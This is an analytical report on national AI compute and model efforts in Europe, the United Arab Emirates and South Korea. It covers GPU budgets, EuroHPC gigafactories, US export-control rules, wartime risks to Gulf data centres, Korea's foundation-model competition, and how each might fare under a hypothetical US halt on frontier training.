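The seven governments are considering giving the laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips were H100s running at half of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year. That is above California's frontier threshold but about a third of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. With chips as fast as Mistral's GB300s, the same hours would provide about 90 per cent of Grok 4's estimated training compute each year.

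Both results assume that one model gets all the hours and that all the chips are in one place. Libnanews notes that the launch document names neither the sites nor each country's share of the hours. If the hours were split across seven national machines, they would be useful for many medium-sized experiments but nearly useless for one very large run.

Much of this computing time would presumably come from machines that governments have already bought or ordered, in which case it adds little to Europe's total compute. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) finds the same pattern across EU policy, with the Commission announcing large sums made up of money already committed. Its example is €1 billion for the adoption of AI, which the Commission presented as a milestone in 2026 although it had set a similar goal in 2018. The new laboratory is a better case than that one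 because it has new private money.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). They have turned some of the centres that house them into a network of 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. The largest EuroHPC machine in service, Jupiter at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. France has also ordered Alice Recoque, which AMD (2026) described in April as the country's planned first exascale computer, able to do a billion billion high-precision calculations a second.

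The next step is "gigafactories", for which the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion plan in February 2025. According to the Commission, 77 groups proposed sites in 16 countries. Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as an AI factory, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The comparison probably refers to the largest AI factories. Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* gives the cost of the biggest one as €600 million, which would buy a little over 20,000 H100s at Scher and colleagues' price.

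The formal competition opened only on 30 July 2026. It will support up to seven sites with up to €10 billion of EU and national money, which the Commission hopes will attract at least €20 billion from investors. WAM's *Brussels launches €30 billion plan to build seven AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU will pay up to €500 million for each site in one category and up to €1 billion for each site in the other. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) puts four sites in the first category and three in the second, so the EU would pay at most €5 billion and national governments would presumably pay the rest of the €10 billion.

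Applications closed on 12 November. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should start operating within 18 months of its contract being signed. A consortium that signed in mid-2027 would open its site by around the end of 2028. The Commission has letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get chips. These letters are not orders, and consortia that have not yet won a site have probably not bought many chips for it.

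In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to train an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The contest was open only to companies based in the EU and under EU control, and the winner must publish the weights (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*). The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC's existing machines for a year (aicentral, *Sovereign Compute*). If those machines together equalled 100,000 H100s, which is a guess, the prize would be the use of up to 2,500 H100s.

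The table puts these amounts on one scale. The last column assumes 16-bit numbers, half of peak speed and no other users.

| Compute | Status in December 2026 | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of Grok 4's estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's prize | Awarded in June, for one year | About 2,500 (a guess) | 13 years |
| The new laboratory's hours | Under consideration | About 11,400 | 2.8 years |
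| Jupiter | In service | About 24,000 | 16 months |
| One gigafactory | Not built, possible from late 2028 | 100,000 | 4 months |

EUROPA therefore cannot train a frontier model in its year, however many parameters the model has. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion and is still well behind the leaders. The gigafactories are the only public machines big enough for frontier training at the leaders' speed, but one developer would need most of a site for months, and the sites are meant to serve start-ups, universities, industrial companies and public bodies. *Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, doubted that EuroHPC's machines would help anyone train a frontier model, partly because it expected no company to get a large enough share of them. The gigafactories' rules could cause the same problem.

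Electricity is another obstacle, because a gigafactory needs hundreds of megawatts at one site. interface, a European think tank, points out that OpenAI paused a British data centre in April 2026 because of high power costs and uncertain regulation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's more basic objection is that the Commission seems to assume a shortage of compute is the main reason Europe lags. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU has about 30 per cent more AI professionals per head than the United States, but that three-quarters of European AI doctoral students at American universities stay there for at least five years. More chips might bring some of them back, but higher pay and investors willing to risk large sums probably matter as much.

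### Europe's share of the world's compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, estimates the continent's current share of AI compute at roughly 5 per cent, down from 6 to 7 per cent in early 2025. It projects that the share will rise to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5 per cent in 2031 as the rest of the world builds faster. Europe's AI data centre capacity would still grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031.

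The European numbers come from a list of existing and announced data centres of at least 10 megawatts, and the forecast assumes that companies build most of what they have announced. Some companies will not do so, while other projects are still secret or missing from the list. France would have 37 per cent of Europe's compute in 2031, and Norway and Germany would have 9 per cent each. "Europe" includes countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Britain.

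Europe 2031 adapts its forecast of the world total from an earlier one by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. It expects the total to grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth would slow from a factor of 2.2 now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because chip factories cannot get enough extreme-ultraviolet machines from ASML. As a check, Europe 2031 estimates that there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031, and that they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts if half their capacity went to AI chips.

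The present share may be too high. If the world total only doubled during 2026, to 60 gigawatts, Europe's 2 gigawatts would be about 3 per cent of it. The forecast also counts machines by location, regardless of owner. Europe 2031 argues that a continent with a large share of compute is harder to cut off from foreign models. This is plausible for machines under European control, but much less so for an American company's data centre in Norway.

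In a more ambitious version of the scenario, Europe reaches 15 per cent by 2031, or about 56 gigawatts. Most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 and 2031, even if governments had decided to build it in 2026. Europe would also have to use ASML's importance as leverage to persuade Washington to send it more American chips. A halt with supply controls would end that plan unless the bargaining worked.

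### What a European frontier model would cost

The largest figure in the debate is roughly €800 billion over three years. In her newspaper column *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Soumaya Keynes writes that "some" imagine the EU could catch up by spending that much on a frontier model, an idea she compares to her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. She does not give the original estimate or a breakdown, so it is unclear where the figure comes from and whether it covers chips, buildings, power, salaries or all of them.

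The €800 billion estimate is about $920 billion at the exchange rate in the gigafactory announcement. Even if half of that went on buildings and power, the other half would buy 7.7 million GB300 chips at the price in Mistral's March loan. Those would equal about 19 million H100s, nearly as many as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nobody needs that many for one model, so the estimate makes sense only if it covers keeping up with American companies that are still expanding, with enough machines to serve customers as well.

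*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* addresses the same concern about cost with a different plan. More than a dozen experts, including the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion, wrote it between May and September 2026. They want Europe to commit €100 billion to data centres and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, which would raise its share of world compute from 5 to 15 per cent by 2030, according to Tech.eu.

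The €100 billion and the €800 billion would pay for different things, although they are sometimes compared as prices for the same thing. The full plan costs €1.6 trillion, twice the €800 billion, and does not depend on Europe having its own frontier model. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) argues that a successful European project would be extremely expensive, so it concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models. It suggests that Europe might obtain that access more easily if it hosted more of the computing hardware.

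Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, has different priorities. On 30 November 2026 he gave the Commission a blueprint that asks for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. He thinks Europe has only 12 to 18 months to act, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). He also proposed an industry-funded European chip-design company, with its first designs ready by 2028. It would pool orders from makers of cars, aircraft, weapons and robots, according to InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026). The Paris summit endorsed the idea. These proposals would help companies put AI into products and factories, but would do little for anyone training the largest models.

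Economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel had made a similar argument two years earlier. In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), they judged the cost of catching up too high for EU budgets and explored how Europe could prosper with less advanced AI.

If the US halted, a developer could try to match the last American models for a few per cent of the €800 billion. Buying access to American models would become less attractive, because they would stop improving and Washington might withhold them. The case for industrial AI would hardly change, because a car maker can use a model that is two years old.

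### Other European builders

AMI Labs in Paris has more money than private partners have promised the joint laboratory. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded the company. FoxxeLabs' *European AI Funding Surge* reports that AMI Labs raised €1.03 billion, although the sum was probably in dollars. It develops world models for robotics, healthcare and manufacturing as an alternative to language models. Its aims overlap heavily with the joint laboratory's, so the two will compete for the same researchers.

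Switzerland has gone further than most governments with a public language model. Its two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with open weights, code and training data recipes. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At a rule-of-thumb six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The Swiss team can train a large model from scratch on a public machine, but it would need far more compute and money to reach the frontier.

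Germany's federal innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a contest to create up to three frontier laboratories. According to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, up to ten teams start, each can win up to €25 million, and the teams left after two years get help raising up to €1 billion each. They would still have to secure that money and then obtain chips.

### What a laboratory opening in 2027 could do during a halt

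The joint laboratory will not be frontier-capable in 2027, even if it opens on time with all the hours it might receive.

A halt that applied only to training on US territory could make it harder for the joint laboratory to start. American companies would want chips, electricity and researchers in Europe for the training they could no longer do at home, and they could pay more than a non-profit with €160 million a year.

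The laboratory would fare much better under a company-wide halt. Experienced people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would be looking for work, and the gigafactories could still buy American chips. AMD could legally supply chips, but a broad law might treat its engineers' help with a European frontier training run as taking part in that run. If the governments replaced that help and gave the laboratory most of a gigafactory at the end of 2028, it could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 2029.

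Under supply controls, the gigafactories might never receive their chips, and Europe would have to rely on machines already installed, such as Jupiter. Suppose the halt fixed the frontier at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the extrapolated size of the largest runs of mid-2026, and the compute needed to match it kept falling threefold a year. Two years later, matching it would take about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which Jupiter could do in seven months. The scientists who now use Jupiter would have to stop, the real frontier at the time of a halt would be higher, and the threefold rate might not last. Even so, a European project with one existing machine could plausibly reach an old American level by around 2030.

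The joint laboratory is unlikely to run that project. Seven governments would have to agree to abandon its planned research and use its compute for a single language model, and some might prefer to join the halt. Mistral already has a team that has trained a trillion-parameter model. It also promised at the Paris summit to develop European computing capacity with ASML, according to HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. If European governments wanted a frontier model quickly, lending Jupiter to Mistral would save at least the year or two that a new laboratory needs to hire staff and get them working well together.

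## The United Arab Emirates: G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI

The United Arab Emirates has far more money for AI than Europe's joint laboratory, and it is building data centres many times the size of Mistral's. But American companies will run most of the chips in them, and the country's own models are further from the frontier than Mistral's. The technology company G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), all in Abu Dhabi, have trained the country's best-known models.

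### Who controls the three

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing, and another, Khazna, builds and runs data centres. The other investors include Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala, the American firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, which has a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

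The Technology Innovation Institute is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a body of the Abu Dhabi government. MBZUAI is a state-backed graduate university founded in 2019.

Mubadala managed about $385 billion across all industries in 2025, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026). It set up the fund MGX with G42 to invest in AI, and MGX became an early investor in Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Much of Abu Dhabi's AI money therefore goes to American companies rather than Emirati models.

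### Falcon, Jais and K2

The Institute came closest to the frontier in September 2023 with Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The Institute says it trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. These were Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Assuming the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a fifth of outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier.

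The Institute then turned to smaller models. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion. Models of this size are cheap to run, but training them does little to prepare a team to train a frontier model.

In August 2023, G42 and MBZUAI released Jais, a language model built mainly for Arabic, which has much less text on the web than English. They developed it with Cerebras, a Californian chip company. They trained the first version, which had 13 billion parameters, on about 395 billion tokens. In 2024 they made a 70-billion-parameter version by further training Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

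MBZUAI's K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. K2 Think, which the university and G42 released in September 2025, is a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning. They built it on the weights of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think V2, from January 2026, uses the university's own 70-billion-parameter model as its base.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Compute for the first training stage (FLOP) |
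|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras | August 2023 | 13 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba did this stage |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | January 2026 | 70 billion | 6 × 10^24, if it used 15 trillion tokens |

The token count in the last row is a guess that uses the figure for Switzerland's Apertus, a model of the same size. If it is about right, MBZUAI's largest training run used an eightieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

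The Emirati models also trail on tests. No model from outside the United States and China beat the preview of Mistral Large 4 on Artificial Analysis' index in October, so any Emirati model tested on that version of the index must have been at least 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, still treats Jais and K2 Think as signs that the country can compete, which is fair for Arabic and for small open models.

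The country's largest companies buy more capable models from America. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to plan oil production on OpenAI's platform, although ADNOC already had its own system based on a 70-billion-parameter model.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes two projects that press reports often confuse. The UAE-US AI Campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, and everything beyond the first phase is still only planned.

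The country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January that the project would cost more than $30 billion, 50% more than the spring 2025 estimate. Cabral applies that figure to the whole campus, while The Straits Times applies it to the first gigawatt. The second reading is more plausible because, at Mistral's ratio of chips to power and the chip price in its March loan, the chips alone for 5 gigawatts would cost about $95 billion.

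Most progress reports come from people with an interest in the project. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said the first chips had arrived by 9 May (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, an executive at Khazna said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed within about a year of the announcement and that customers would receive capacity in 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes officials who put the first phase at 500 megawatts, which matches no other account. In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had progressed.

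If the first 200 megawatts supported as many chips per megawatt as Mistral's site, they would power about 63,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to roughly 160,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, these chips could repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in three months. A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the extrapolated size of the largest runs of mid-2026, would take about a year. The first 200 megawatts would therefore be enough for a frontier run if one developer had all of the capacity.

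OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, and Emirati developers have no published right to a share of it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The partners describe the cluster mainly as a place to run models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said it would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models, and Al Otaiba said the campus could serve roughly half the world's population. The same chips can train models, but a developer that has promised them to customers would first have to break or renegotiate those promises.

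Microsoft is building separately and plans to spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). Amazon and Google also have data centres there.

Electricity is less of a problem than in Europe because state companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. The country's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, and Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much. A solar and battery project due in 2027 should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, and a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant will serve data centres near the campus.

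### Why the country does not have 23 million chips

Some rankings credit the Emirates with about 23 million H100-equivalents, which would put it second only to the United States. That cannot be a count of installed chips, because Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chip makers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

The electricity figures also rule it out. At the power per chip used earlier for Colossus 2, 23 million H100-equivalents would draw about 26 gigawatts. The entire country used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 20 gigawatts. Its data centres used 3 terawatt-hours, enough to run only about 300,000 H100-equivalents even if all of that electricity had gone to AI.

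The figure of 23 million H100-equivalents probably comes from adding up announced projects as if they were finished. A complete 5-gigawatt campus could hold that many only with chips about five times as efficient as the mix OpenAI was using in 2025. Nvidia may sell such chips by the time anyone builds the campus, but the figure is at best a forecast, and it depends on four gigawatts that nobody has started building.

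### What Washington asks for its chips

The Biden administration limited chip sales to the Emirates because it feared the technology would reach China. The Trump administration approved the first large sales in late 2025, allowing G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300-class chips. That many chips could complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in five and a half months at 40 per cent of peak speed.

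A broader rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026 and moved the country into the group of Washington's closest export-control partners. For most members of that group, BIS does not enforce a licence requirement for AI chips. But as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out, BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates and listed the exceptions by name.

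| Buyer in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips under the July rule | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | None |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors and grantees of government agencies | Licence | – |

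The July rule does not mention the Institute or MBZUAI. The Institute belongs to a government council, so it might count as a government agency, which would give it a more secure right to chips than G42 has. MBZUAI looks more like a grantee. Most buyers without an exemption can still expect approval, because officials must presume it under the November rule on remote access.

G42 and Core42 lose their exemption in April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. The Commerce Department has not defined the phrase. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control specialists had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 could perhaps meet the condition by incorporating in an American state, selling a majority of its shares to Americans, or placing its most sensitive work under a separate American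 board.

Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had discussed selling a majority stake, but the company has not announced a deal. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements.

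The security conditions are partly voluntary. In February 2026 G42 announced that it would develop a system to protect American chips in its data centres. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the system would track chips cryptographically, check who was using them and give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was gaining improper access (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The purpose is to keep Chinese users out. Such a system would presumably also reveal a training run that occupied tens of thousands of chips for months, so G42 could not easily continue frontier work in secret during a halt.

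The Emirates also agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. According to CoinGape, G42 had already dropped Huawei equipment and sold its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024. Microsoft announced its investment in G42 that April. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

The break with China is less complete in software than in hardware. K2 Think depended on Chinese weights more than a year after G42 had given up its Chinese hardware, and anyone can download such weights without permission from Beijing or Washington. Returning to Chinese chips would be much harder, because Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes and the UAE would lose its American suppliers as soon as it ordered Chinese chips.

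Abu Dhabi has begun to add partners in Europe. In October 2026, during a visit by President Macron, G42 and MBZUAI signed separate memoranda with AMI Labs, a Paris company developing world models, according to EnterpriseAM's *More UAE-France cooperation, M42, Adia, Hotpack lock in overseas* (2026). G42's memorandum covers cloud infrastructure and AI models. Memoranda commit the parties to little, and AMI Labs also needs American chips.

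The favourable terms could change with American politics. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. MGX later used that company's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the Binance exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress when G42's exemption comes up for renewal in April.

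### What the war in Iran changed

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that showed Stargate UAE on a map as a possible target. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

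Khazna, which is building the campus, says that its own data centres kept running throughout and that construction continued because it had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on site. The completed building shells support part of this account.

Six people told Reuters in September that the government was revising plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, caverns in the northern mountains. The first phase is to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

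Splitting the campus would raise costs, since every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. It would also limit the largest training runs, which work best when the chips are close together. Splitting would matter less if the UAE only had to match a fixed frontier, because a single 200-megawatt site could do a run of the present size in about a year.

Delay may matter more than dispersal. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the financial return on data centres in different countries and ranked the United States and the Emirates first, mainly because large projects there start operating soonest. An 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the Emirates to fourth. The model covers only returns to investors, so it is of little use for judging a government that wants chips for strategic reasons and will accept a loss. Epoch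 AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI without derailing the worldwide expansion.

The war also improved the country's access to chips. Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and officials then lobbied the White House for better export treatment. The July rule cites the Emirati role in the war as one of its reasons. But in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

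### Money without control

Abu Dhabi could easily pay for a frontier training run. At the price in Mistral's March loan, 63,000 GB300 chips would cost about $3.8 billion, around 1 per cent of Mubadala's portfolio. Buildings, power and failed experiments would add several billion more, which the state could also afford. Experienced staff are a bigger obstacle, since no Emirati team has reported a training run above 10^25 FLOP, but Abu Dhabi could offer very high salaries to researchers who lost their jobs in a US halt.

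The government has much less power over the chips. If the United States halted training only on its own soil, OpenAI could move frontier training runs to Abu Dhabi, though they would remain under American management. Stargate UAE would then become one of the more valuable sites in the world. If the halt also covered American companies abroad, OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft would have to stop training there, but the machines could still serve existing models.

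G42's own chips would then be the country's main hope of continuing AI development. Becoming an American company would best secure G42's chip supply, but it would also bring G42 under the halt. Emirati leaders have to decide before April 2027 whether G42 should become American, unless BIS renews the exemption. EnterpriseAM describes this as a choice between keeping a national champion and guaranteeing it chips. The possibility of a halt makes keeping G42 Emirati more valuable.

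If Washington also withheld chips, G42 could keep using the ones it had but could not replace any that failed or that Iran destroyed. The Emirati government could in theory take over the American-run clusters on its territory, but it would have to run them without their operators' software and staff, and it would be confronting the country that helps defend it against Iranian missiles. Because it considers itself under threat of attack, it is very unlikely to do that to continue developing language models.

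Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is HUMAIN, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund created in May 2025. HUMAIN develops the Arabic model family ALLaM, whose best-known version has 34 billion parameters, and its agreement with Mistral gives it a possible partner for larger models. It plans to build up to 500 megawatts of data centres with Nvidia over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to UA.News. This first order alone could complete a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in about ten and a half months if used for nothing else. In late 2025 HUMAIN received permission to buy up to 35,000 such chips, the same number as G42. But Saudi Arabia has no counterpart to the July rule and still needs an American licence for each purchase. It also has less experience than the UAE in training large models, though nobody has asked HUMAIN to become an American company.

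## South Korea's national foundation-model competition

South Korean companies run the clusters that produce the country's national models, whereas American companies will run most of the new chips in the Emirates. Two of the South Korean companies have trained models with more than 500 billion parameters. Since 2025 the government has made such companies compete for public chips and data. Three teams remain: LG AI Research, part of the industrial group LG; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; and Upstage, a start-up. The government will choose two of them in February 2027. It has concluded that the competition cannot produce a frontier model and is planning a separate, much larger project.

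### Rules and money

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the competition in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted a Korean model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the leading foreign ones. Fifteen groups applied. The ministry shortlisted ten and in August chose five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, the cloud arm of the internet company Naver, and NC AI, which belongs to a video-game company. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the ministry rejected applicants including Kakao, the telecoms company KT and the start-up Motif Technologies.

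*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the format as a tournament. Every six months the ministry scores the models, eliminates the weakest team and moves that team's resources to the remaining teams. Benchmarks count for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25.

For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues estimate the total public budget at about $350 million, or 0.7 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

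### What counts as training from scratch

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. NC AI missed a benchmark threshold. Naver met the performance standard, but the ministry disqualified it because its model used parts of Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

Those parts were encoders, smaller networks that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. According to Kan and colleagues, they were separate from the main language model and fed their output into it. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* therefore overstates the case when it describes Naver's entry as a fine-tuned foreign model. Naver argued that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time.

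The rules were unclear about which open-source parts a team could use, and the ministry settled on a standard only after the teams had submitted their models. A team may copy the architecture (the published design) of a foreign network, but it must train all the weights itself from scratch.

This standard tests whether a team can carry out the first and most expensive stage of training. A company that only adapts Chinese models would depend on China to keep publishing them. But encoders need far less compute than the language model, so Naver's breach is only weak evidence that it can't train a large language model. The standard also covers only weights, though the project relies on Nvidia's NeMo training software and open Nemotron datasets, according to Nvidia's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*.

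The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it opened a contest for the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to enter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Motif and another start-up, Trillion Labs, applied, and the ministry chose Motif.

### The second round and Motif's elimination

In August the ministry eliminated Motif, although Motif's model scored highest of the four on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Motif also earned high marks for technical independence because it had designed its own architecture and tokenizer (Money Today,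 2026).

The scoring system explains much of the result. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only four points in the total. The best and worst teams were five points apart in user tests, and officials said Motif did worse than the others on usability and practical application.

The overall scores were close. SK Telecom received 70.6 points and Upstage 69.9, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026). Together with the published averages, these totals imply that Motif finished less than five points behind third-placed LG.

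Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry replied that all four teams had helped set the criteria, which it revises every six months as AI advances, according to Kim (2026) in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*. Critics had also accused competitors of tuning their models to the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorising, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

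The ministry probably eliminated the wrong team if the competition was meant to find the one most likely to approach the frontier, though a competition for useful national models can reasonably reward usability.

### How good the Korean models are

All four companies released the weights of the models they entered in August. The table also shows the 2 December scores from ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. The two columns are not comparable because the index changed between the two dates.

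| Developer | Model in August | Parameters | Index, August (version 4.1.1) | Index, December (version 5.0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | 8 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | 9 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | – | 37 | 14 (Solar Pro 4) |
| Motif (eliminated) | Motif 3 | – | 47 | Not ranked |

The leader in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. The best Korean model scored about a fifth of that and took an average of 50 minutes per task, against 6.8 minutes for similar models. Index points are not percentages of ability, so these scores are not enough to determine whether a model meets the 95 per cent target, but on any plausible reading the best Korean model is far below it.

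The August result also does not prove that Motif 3 is better than Mistral Large 4. A preview of Mistral Large 4 led all models from outside the United States and China on a later version of the index, so Motif 3 must have either scored lower on that version or not been included.

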